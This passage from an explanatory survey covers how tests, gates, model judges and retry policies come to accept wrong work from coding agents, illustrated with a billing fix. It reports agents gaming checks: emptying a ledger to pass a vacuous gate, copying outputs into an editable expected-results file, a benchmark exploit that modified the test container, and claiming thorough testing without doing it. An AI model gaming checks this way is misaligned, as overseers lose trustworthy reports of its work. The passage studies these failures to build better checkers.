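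The datasets did not include human response sets, so the researchers simulated a range of possible ones based on how the model judges behaved. The size of the effect for real raters is uncertain. If it is large, a fairly small amount of extra rating may be enough to correct for it, since collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

### How well model judges apply rubrics

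A rubric breaks a broad judgement into narrower ones that people may find easier to agree on. Researchers usually evaluate a rubric-based judge by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A common measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each decided whether 30 responses contained a particular rubric violation. The model judge's verdicts matched theirs 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Pairs of people who rated the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

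*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports similar results for open-ended science answers. The model judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts at a κ of 0.77 for memorization, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, all within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

On these rubrics, a model judge can do about as well as one more human rater. This does not show that the human ratings were correct, and people already applied these criteria fairly consistently. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, where people agreed less, the judge matched the most common human label more often when more raters had chosen it. On a two-way scale, it scored 0.80 on items where three or four of the five raters agreed and 0.755 where only two did.

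Human and model raters may also agree well on average but poorly on single items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. For individual samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the researchers compared average ratings for each of the 25 models. A harness has to accept or reject one piece of work at a time, so the correlations for individual samples are more relevant. A judge that can rank two agents over hundreds of tasks may still be too unreliable to decide whether to accept a single fix.

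The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same judge gave consistent answers on repeated trials 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. For comparison, the paper cites human agreement of 81% and 66% in two earlier settings. Asking one model repeatedly can therefore produce a stable verdict that another model would not give.

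Some disagreements between model judges and people are mild. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the model judge, with its label and explanation visible, and found its label acceptable in many of them. Both labels may have been reasonable, or the explanation may have persuaded the annotators. *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating this second round as an independent measure of agreement.

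### What a check can still guarantee

A check can establish that a named panel or procedure approved the work, because approval is an event that can be recorded. The record has to show who reviewed the code, which version they saw, what question they answered and how each of them voted.

The check can also establish that agreement reached a stated level. Whether other programmers would probably agree depends on how the company chose the panel. Suppose exactly half of all programmers would call the code clear, and the company picks ten at random who vote independently. The chance that at least six vote "clear" is 38%, so a vote of 6 to 4 is weak evidence that most programmers would approve. The chance that at least eight do is only 5.5%, so a vote of 8 to 2 is much better evidence. The company's own billing team is not a random sample of programmers, so its vote mainly shows what that team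 thinks.

Nine model judges usually count for less than nine independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, the formula gives about two votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports this same reduction for panels of language models.

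Finally, a check can establish that listed defects are absent. A program can confirm that the new code has no function over 60 lines, no unused variables and no block copied from elsewhere in the service. Programmers who disagree about what makes code good may still agree on a list like this. Passing the check is no evidence that the code is free of other defects.

The company can combine such a list with a model judge and accept code only if it passes both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding the judge in this way cannot raise the false-accept rate α, because the combination accepts only work that the fixed check would also have accepted. This holds however bad the judge is, and whichever work the company regards as wrong. The false-reject rate may rise, however, because the judge can reject correct work that the fixed check would have passed. If the company instead accepted code that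 passed either check, a persuaded or careless judge could let through code with a listed defect.

### Whether approval is enough

The argument for relying on such procedures is that companies already do so with code written by people. Reviewers approve a change and the company releases it, but nobody claims that the approval proved its quality. If the company's real requirement is that the billing team be willing to maintain the code, the team's informed approval almost meets that requirement by itself. A written procedure also lets people see the standard and object to it. Guerdan and colleagues similarly let the user of a judge decide how to treat contested items. For example, a content moderator may choose to remove any comment that is toxic under at least one reasonable reading.

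One objection to these procedures is that they measure approval rather than quality. All the reviewers may like code that later proves hard to change, especially if they learned the same habits, and the programmers who will maintain it years later are not among them. Using models as judges adds uncertainty about how good the judges are. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that using them without any trusted scores accounts for sampling variation but ignores this uncertainty. Collecting more verdicts from the same judges does not remove it.

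The objection is strongest for the factual part of claim (e). A reviewer who calls the code easy to maintain is making a forecast, which the company can compare with the time later changes take. If such forecasts are poor, the reviewer's approval was not enough. The objection is weaker for the choice between one long function and six short ones, where the company can measure only what programmers prefer. It still has to decide whose preferences count, and no checker can derive that from the code.

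For the billing fix, the company might require that the code contain none of the listed defects and that two of the three programmers who maintain the service approve the final version. A checker can return pass or fail on this requirement. The agent's original sentence remains unresolved, but the harness doesn't need to keep the task open for it, as it would for the refund claim. Timing later changes could settle how easy the code is to change, but not whether long or short functions are clearer. Whoever is responsible for the billing service has to choose a style, which the company can then add to the requirement for the agent's next task.

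## How tests, gates and model judges come to accept wrong work

Whether the billing fix stops a repeated request from causing a second charge is a question of fact, unlike the choice between one long function and six short ones. The harness has the code and can run it, but it may still accept a broken fix, because a checker can have the evidence it needs and use it badly.

### Incomplete tests

Suppose the test for the fix sends a payment request, waits for the reply, and sends the same request again. The old code charges twice and the new code charges once, so the test passes. The test doesn't cover a customer tapping the button twice on the real website, which sends two requests within a few milliseconds. Both requests can check for an earlier charge before either has recorded one, and the customer is then charged twice.

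Published tests have similar gaps, even after expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real problem in open-source Python code, and hidden tests check the fix. Its creators had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. *Veritas* cites a later audit that found tests accepting wrong fixes in 26 of the 500 remaining tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for the same fault in SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified. In 9.4% of the tasks, the most common problem software engineers named was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%.

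### Vacuity

A check can also pass because the thing it should examine is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this vacuity, a term they take from earlier work on formal verification. A gate is vacuous if its condition holds when the agent's files are absent or empty, so an agent can pass it by deleting its work.

In one task, the agent had to repair a ledger that did not balance. The gate checked that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions without a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions.

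A checker's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a file of known law reporters, the series that publish court decisions. It checked only the citations that matched this pattern. An invented case in a reporter missing from the file never matched, so the gate found nothing to check and passed the document.

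Reviewers easily miss these faults because each condition is correct when read alone. For example, "every transaction has a category" is true even when there are no transactions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 vacuous tests among the 2,811 test functions for their own software. Three were security tests, including one requiring that no tool accept a file path, and all three still passed when the researchers prevented any tools from loading.

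In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found vacuous checks in published benchmarks. They dropped 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another task, the checker opened a web page in a browser to see whether the page triggered an alert. If the browser failed to start, the checker treated the page as having no alert.

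The remedy is to require that the thing exists before checking its properties. The repaired ledger gate has a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing, so it also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. Somebody has to set the minimum that must be present, and setting it too high makes the gate reject correct work. For the billing fix, the harness should confirm that the double-charge test ran, since "no test failed" is also true if no test ran.

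### Self-attestation

Suppose the company requires the new billing code to produce the invoice totals listed in a file of expected results. If the agent can edit that file, it can run its code and copy the resulting totals into it. The totals will then match exactly even if they are wrong, and requiring the file to exist does not prevent this.

A check extracts a value from its subject and applies a criterion to it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check self-attested if the subject can set that value whether or not the required property holds.

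*Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in a container (an isolated software environment) that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output as valid.

The component being checked can also be a gate rather than the agent. The harness that Bhardwaj and colleagues built requires a written reason with every passing verdict. To check that the reason wasn't blank, the harness originally called the text object's own function for stripping surrounding spaces and tested whether anything was left. A gate could return an empty text object whose custom stripping function produced "looks-fine", and the harness accepted it. The repaired harness uses Python's built-in stripping function, which the object cannot replace.

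In each case, the company can fix the problem by taking the value from somewhere the agent cannot write to. It can store the expected invoice totals out of the agent's reach and run the tests in a fresh environment that the agent has never had access to.

### Confident wording

A model judge often reads the agent's description of its work alongside the evidence. The billing agent might write, "I tested simultaneous payments thoroughly, and a duplicate charge is now impossible", even though the log contains only the test that waits for a reply. A judge that treats this claim as evidence may accept the fix. A program that counts charges in a database returns the same number however confident the agent sounds.

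Veritas, the checker-writing system described earlier, therefore gives state priority over the log. If comparing the initial and final states can show whether a requirement was met, the log cannot override the result, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

A judge can also notice a fault and give it too little weight. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to make a database query faster without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent compared the old and new results on the original database, while in the failed run it made a new database and never made that comparison. The judge recognised the difference but described it in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". Neither this example nor the rule in Veritas measures how much confident wording raises a judge's false-accept rate.

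### Measuring a gate with broken artifacts

To estimate a gate's false-accept rate α, somebody needs work that they know is wrong. If the gate's author invents the examples, they will tend to be the mistakes the author already had in mind when writing the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead make broken versions of accepted files:

1. They start with a file that an agent produced and the gate accepted.
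2. A program applies a fixed operation that must make the file wrong, such as emptying it or replacing its content with filler text. The operation determines the label "wrong" before the gate runs.
3. The program also makes harmless changes to some files, which the gate should continue to accept.
4. They run the gate on all the files and count its mistakes in each direction.

The program that alters the files cannot import or read the gate's code, and an automatic test enforces this. Fixing the labels in advance also matters. If the researchers had assumed that every altered file the gate accepted was harmless and discarded it, they would have measured α = 0 for any gate.

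These mechanical changes affect one file at a time, so they cannot test a requirement about how two files relate. Five coding agents therefore wrote a second set of broken work. They saw each task's purpose but not its checker, and tried to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intent. For instance, they kept every required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation underneath. This set exposed 16 faults.

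Bhardwaj and colleagues count 47 defects in gates they had reviewed and shipped. Thirty-four were false accepts, 14 of which remained after a partial repair. Two were false rejects. In the other 11, the gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the file.

This last kind of defect can hide others. At one stage, 84 of the 233 mechanically altered files returned "could not run" and were left out of the calculation. This removed the difficult cases, so the gates appeared to have a perfect false-accept rate. Anyone who measures α should therefore report how many cases had no verdict.

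### Why no false accepts became 23.3%

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 broken files and rejected none of the 62 files with harmless changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the same gates, unaltered, on a new kind of change that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The results included documents with headings and no text, records with all the required fields left blank, and programs whose functions did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 broken files (23.3%) and again rejected none of the harmless changes, of which there were 35.

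The earlier result was zero because they had scored the gates on the same set of broken files they had used to find and fix the gates' faults. The score showed that there were no more faults to find with this set, but it was little evidence about how the gates would handle other kinds of wrong work.

The mechanical operations in the first set all destroyed the whole file, including its headings, so they could not expose a gate that accepts headings with nothing under them. The researchers had fixed this fault in the runbook gate described earlier but had left it in three similar gates. One of those gates passed a data-processing agreement in which every clause was blank.

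The 23.3% is not a general false-accept rate for these gates either, because the new changes targeted a particular weakness and agents' real mistakes will be a different mixture. The gates at first appeared to accept 21 of 67 broken files, but seven of the 21 had been mislabeled and did meet their requirements, which left 14 of 60. One requirement banned fixed waiting times in tests, and emptying the test functions had removed them.

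Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their own system. They chose the tasks and wrote both the gates and the operations that broke the files, so a fault they hadn't thought of could be missing from both. When two commercial coding agents later audited the harness, they found self-attested checks, including the one that accepted an empty reason. Altering work files could not have revealed these faults, because they were in the harness itself. The method is useful to others, but a company has to apply it to its own gates to learn their error rates.

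### Correct work that fails

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name failed before the tests examined what it did.
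- In 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description did not ask for. In one task, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, which means at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. A flawed test may reject only some of the correct solutions to its task, so 59.4% is not a false-reject rate either.

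In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. An agent review judged 200 of those broken, while engineers judged 249 broken. Both totals include tasks whose tests are too weak and tasks whose tests are too strict. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may be better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because overly strict tests lower its models' scores.

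People who write checkers may find false rejects harder to anticipate than false accepts. Before they built their set of broken files, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults by reading the checkers and trying examples. The gates' documentation mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. In one false reject, a gate rejected an exclamation mark that the standard for commit messages allows. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible explanation is that authors know what they chose not to check and often haven't thought of the valid answers their checker rejects.

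### Checkers written by models

People have to write tests for each new kind of task, and companies would like models to do this instead. VerifierBench measures how well this works on 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. A model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and writes a program to check the agent's work. Yin and colleagues then run the program on solutions the model hasn't seen, 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong. The correct solutions include alternative ways of completing the task, and 798 of the wrong ones are attacks that exploit gaps in a checker, fake signs of success or interfere with the check.

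Yin and colleagues labelled each solution when they constructed it and compared the label with the verdict of the benchmark's own checker. They also audited the checkers and, as a result, excluded 45 of their 267 tasks. On the remaining tasks, the labels and the official verdicts agreed in every case, although a label and a verdict could still both be wrong.

The checkers written by 19 models passed between 21.1% and 70.2% of the correct solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the wrong ones. The remaining 3.7% to 20.8% of wrong solutions are an upper limit on the false-accept rates, because some of them made a checker crash or return no valid verdict. For attacks alone, false-accept rates ranged from 0.8% to 13.6%. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its checkers passed 67.4% of the correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones.

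A checker can have a low false-accept rate simply because it rejects too much. In the detailed records for nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the explicit false rejects. One checker for a banking task rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless query that was missing from its list of permitted tools.

The models tested their checkers, but the tests often overlooked the same cases as the checkers. In one task, the agent could leave out an argument that had a default value. The checker treated the missing argument as empty instead of using the default, but the model tested the checker only on solutions that supplied the argument. More tests of that kind would not have exposed the mistake. To find such mistakes, a model has to test its checker on other solutions that the task permits.

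Veritas is designed to avoid such errors by giving the model more guidance. It lists the evidence the checker will receive, provides a library of rules for fields such as finance and airline operations, and gives nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct work from wrong work.

The researchers compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. The table shows how well the generated checkers agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. A missing verdict counts as an error.

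| Benchmark | Veritas | Best ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The two lower rows are a better guide to performance on new tasks, because the researchers developed Veritas using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. They used official verdicts as labels only where the official checker passed an audit, with requirements such as accepting the reference solution and returning the same verdict on three repeated runs.

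When a harness delivered a working checker, the checker's errors were again mostly false rejects. This fits VerifierBench's results, but the two studies share several authors and both rely heavily on constructed solutions. The false-accept rate on agents' natural mistakes could differ.

### Model judges that compare runs

A model judge can assess a run without a program written for the task. Kwok and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench, in which one run had passed the benchmark's tests and the other had failed. Judges that gave whole-number scores gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons.

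To break such ties, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose 15 is the most likely score for both runs, with a probability of 60%. If the other 40% falls on 16 for one run and 14 for the other, their averages are 15.4 and 14.6. With averaging, the judge ranked the successful run higher in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. Random choice would give 50%. Scoring on three separate criteria and combining the results gave 78.3%.

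Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. The gain may have been small because averaging reduces random variation between calls but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A judge with 78% accuracy on pairs ranks two runs correctly 78% of the time, but both runs may be wrong, so this does not mean its false-accept rate is 22%. A gate has to accept or reject a single piece of work, so the company would have to set a passing score and measure α and β at that score.

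### Mistakes that the agent and the checker share

The billing agent might assume that every purchase has exactly one order number and rely on this in both the code and its test. The test would then miss the case described earlier, in which one purchase has two order numbers. If a second copy of the model reviews the code, it may make the same assumption.

In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 complete each task in a benchmark of office work ten times, then judged individual claims in the results against the benchmark's grading criteria. Of the values that all ten runs agreed on, 34% were wrong. Where the runs disagreed, at least one had the correct answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was correct only 47% of the time.

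In the paper's worked example, three runs report a company's revenue. Two take 100 million from a draft, and the third takes 120 million from the final report. All three give the amount in dollars, although the company reports in euros. Comparing the runs reveals that the amounts differ but not that the currency is wrong.

Their system therefore has one part that settles disagreements between runs by examining the source files, and another that looks for evidence against claims on which every run agrees. The same model does all of this. Choosing and revising results this way raised average benchmark scores by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single run. A model can thus find some of its own mistakes if it has to look for outside evidence. But these scores measure the quality of the final work, not how often the checker accepts a wrong result.

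There is less evidence about mistakes shared by different models. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own companion study, in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one failed. Using a different model weakened the association, but changing only the vendor did not. Both agents were doing work rather than checking it, and in a handoff one agent's failure can cause the next one's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, discussed earlier, measured judges more directly and found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

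A fixed-rule gate can also share the agent's mistakes if a model wrote its code. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose testing this by having one model write broken work, then comparing how much of it passes gates written by that model with how much passes gates written by a different one. If more passes the model's own gates, the harness should record which model wrote each gate.

### Combining checkers

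Requiring work to pass a model judge as well as a fixed-rule gate cannot raise α, but it can lower β.

How far α falls depends on how often the two checkers miss the same wrong results. Suppose the gate and the judge each miss 10% of 1,000 wrong results. The gate passes 100. If the judge's errors are independent of the gate's, it passes 10 of those 100, for a combined rate of 1%. If the judge misses exactly the results that the gate misses, it passes all 100, and the combined rate is still 10%.

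For cases in between, let both checkers have the same false-accept rate α, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on wrong work. Then

share missed by both = α² + ρα(1 − α).

With α = 0.1 and the ρ of 0.44 from the earlier nine-judge example, the pair misses about 5%, compared with 10% for one checker and 1% for two checkers whose errors are independent.

The next table assumes that the agent gets 60% of its tasks right, that each checker passes 90% of correct work, and that the checkers' false rejects are independent in both combined cases.

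| | One checker | Both must pass, independent misses | Both must pass, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work accepted (α) | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Correct work accepted (β) | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Accepted work that is correct | 93.1% | 99.2% | 92.4% |

If both checkers miss the same wrong work, the share of accepted work that is correct falls slightly below the figure for one checker, because the second checker blocks some correct work and catches nothing extra. If the checkers' errors are independent, a harness that accepts work when either checker passes it accepts 99% of correct work, but α rises to 19%.

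A company can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same set of broken work and counting the items that both accept. The result depends on the set, which is why the rate changed from zero to 23.3%, so the set should include several kinds of mistake. All these rates are for a single attempt, and a harness that lets the agent retry gives wrong work more chances to pass.

Checkers will probably make fewer of the same mistakes if they use different evidence. For the billing fix, a second model that reads the same code and test may repeat the assumption about order numbers. That assumption would not affect a program that simulates purchases on a copy of the website, including double taps on the payment button, and counts the charges for each purchase.

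## Retrying and revising until the check passes

When the checker rejects the billing fix, the harness usually lets the agent try again. In a retry, the harness discards the rejected code and restarts the agent from the original files. In a revision, it gives the agent the checker's findings, and the agent changes the code it has already written. Either method can produce a correct fix after a failed run, but the harness may also end up accepting a wrong one.

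### Independent attempts

Suppose the harness allows up to N attempts and accepts the first one that passes. Each attempt is correct with probability p, whatever happened on the earlier ones, and the checker's rates α and β stay the same. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- It is correct and passes, with probability pβ.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)α.
- It fails the check, with probability 1 − s, where s = pβ + (1 − p)α.

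To accept correct work on attempt k, the harness must first reject k − 1 attempts, so the probability is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × pβ. Adding this up for attempts 1 to N gives

chance of accepting correct work = (pβ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The chance of accepting anything at all is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Dividing the first by the second gives

precision = pβ / s = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

This formula is the same as for a single check and does not contain N. Extra attempts make it more likely that the harness accepts something, but they don't make the accepted work more trustworthy. The table shows this for a fairly good checker with α = 0.05 and β = 0.95.

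| Chance that one attempt is correct | Attempts allowed | Accepts correct work | Accepts wrong work | Accepts nothing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 28.5% | 3.5% | 68.0% | 89% |
| 30% | 20 | 89.0% | 10.9% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 50% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 0% | 20 | 0% | 64.2% | 35.8% | 0% |

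The last two rows describe an impossible task. For example, the double charge might come from a fault in the payment provider's software, which the agent cannot change. Every attempt is then wrong, but the chance that at least one of 20 passes the check is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Retries are still useful when the agent has a reasonable chance of success. At p = 0.3, they raise the chance of ending with a correct fix from 28.5% to 89%. They also make a stricter checker practical, because a false reject now leads to another attempt instead of failing the task. If the company switches to a checker with α = 0.01 and β = 0.6, precision at p = 0.3 rises to 96%, and the average number of attempts before acceptance rises from 3.1 to 5.3. If a checker never accepts wrong work, precision is 100% for any task the agent can solve at all.

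A strict check can reduce the number of tasks an agent solves if the agent cannot try again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where a model judged an agent's patches (proposed code changes). With one attempt per task, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 reduced the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. This measure counts a wrong patch the same as no patch, but for the billing company a wrong output would be worse than none.

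### Why late acceptances deserve less trust

The formula gives a constant precision for one task, but a company has many tasks and usually does not know which are hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which gave the first full statement of the limit on retries, includes a simple model of this situation.

The numbers in this mathematical model come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The agent succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard tasks, which make up the rest. The tests pass all correct work and a quarter of wrong work, so β = 1 and α = 0.25. Precision is therefore always 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones.

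Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so a rejected task is more likely to be hard. With each further attempt, a larger share of the accepted outputs comes from hard tasks. The following figures come from applying the model's formulas to each attempt.

| Attempt | Chance that a task reaching this attempt is hard | Precision of an acceptance on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
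| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% |

If a harness reports only "passed", a person can't tell whether a fix passed on the first attempt or the fourth. The harness should also record the number of attempts, so that a person can look more closely at fixes that took several.

The table also shows when to stop. Suppose accepting a wrong fix does C times as much harm as accepting a correct fix does good. Another attempt is then worth making only if the precision of fixes accepted on that attempt exceeds C / (1 + C). If C = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the company should allow two attempts. If C = 2, the threshold is 67%, and the company should allow one. If C = 10, it is 91%, and even the first attempt is not worth the risk.

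This calculation ignores the cost of running the agent. If the company knew that all its tasks were equally hard, every attempt would have the same expected value, so it should either keep trying or never start. The best number of attempts is somewhere in between because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard.

### Evidence from coding benchmarks

Stroebl and colleagues tested the limit on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python problems. For each model, they generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted solutions were correct.

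Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. For many models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate on the same problems, so they could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Most of the effect came from problems whose original tests were poor.

In a second experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, a correct solution earned one point and an accepted wrong solution lost between zero and eight. Extra attempts lost no points, yet the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong solution lost four points, the best number was at most five for all four models in the comparison. But for some models, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong acceptances rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number was much higher when wrong solutions lost few points. The researchers found no clear reason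 for this.

These models are old, and the problems are much shorter than the tasks companies now give agents. The limit follows from the mathematics whatever the model, but the best number of attempts depends on which model is used.

Iyengar confirmed the limit in 2026 with a general proof and data from seven benchmarks, although he reused published samples, many from models of the same age. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer for 98% of problems when given thousands of attempts at each. Choosing its most common answer solved only about 43%, so this method often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

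He also found that retrying helps less when problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B solved the average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If all problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar's results also qualify the comparison between weak and strong models. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This does not contradict the 2024 result from Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measures α, the share of wrong work that passes, while the 2024 result is about the share of accepted work that is wrong. A strong model produces fewer wrong solutions, but those may be closer to correct and therefore harder for the tests to catch.

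Suppose the weak model solves 10% of problems and the strong one 90%, and that the tests pass all correct work. Precision is then 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one, even though α is about twenty times higher for the strong model. A company that upgrades its agent therefore has to measure α again, because an estimate based on the old agent's mistakes may be far too low.

More recent models show the same gap between producing a correct solution and choosing it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt was correct for 65.6% of tasks. The best checker tested, which scored each patch against a list of criteria, picked a correct one for 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random pick. The checker achieved more than half of the possible improvement over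 random choice, but for 11.4% of all tasks it chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available.

### Repeating the check instead of the work

A harness can also rerun the check on the same work. If it reruns a model judge until one call approves the fix, the chance of accepting a wrong fix grows with each call, as it does with each new attempt. With α = 0.05 and independent errors, a wrong fix has a 14% chance of being approved within three calls.

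A majority vote avoids this, but judges often make the same mistakes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeated agreement does not establish that a learned judge is sound.

Iyengar shows that, with many attempts, a majority vote lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong work by more than the rate for correct work. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The relative increase was slightly larger for wrong answers, and the extra calls made almost no difference to the share of problems solved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions solved with 16 attempts by 3.3 percentage points.

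### When findings guide the next attempt

When a check rejects an agent's work, most harnesses return feedback on what was wrong, and the agent revises the work. The attempts are therefore not independent, and both p and α can change from one to the next, so the formula with fixed rates no longer applies.

Good findings raise p, since an agent that knows which case failed is more likely to fix it. But they may also raise α, because they give the agent information about the check. Suppose feedback raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 and α from 0.05 to 0.2, with β still at 0.95. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes rises from 28.5% to 47.5%, but precision, the share of accepted fixes that are correct, falls from 89% to 83%.

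*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) found some evidence of this in repairs of real Python bugs. The harness accepted a patch if it passed the tests that revealed the bug, and the researchers later ran each project's full test suite. Among accepted patches, 3 of 54 from plain retries broke other tests, compared with 11 of 71 when the agent could see the record of its failed attempt and 3 of 67 when it was given lessons drawn from the failure.

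The numbers are small, and many of the broken tests concerned formatting or timing. The paper suggests that seeing how a patch failed may encourage the agent to aim the next one at those tests. In general, optimising against a check can produce work that passes without meeting the requirement.

Revision can also spoil work that was already correct. Let r be the chance that a revision repairs wrong work and d the chance that it breaks correct work. The success rate after the revision is

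p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r,

which is an improvement only if (1 − p)r is greater than pd. For an agent that already solves 71% of its tasks, a 5% chance of breaking correct work cancels out a 12% chance of repairing wrong work.

*Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents sometimes break a correct patch by continuing to work on it. Some repair the damage, but others finish with the task unsolved. Agents left to themselves also seldom fix a wrong patch after it has passed their own tests. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25% to 34% of runs that passed a self-test did so with a wrong patch, and only 2% to 6% went on to reach a correct one.

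### Seventeen designs for checking a coding agent

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs for organising checks and revisions, using seven coding models. They ran 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, normally three times per model and design. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and about 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows each design's average gain in percentage points and its cost, relative to running without the design.

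| Type of design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to test the work (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
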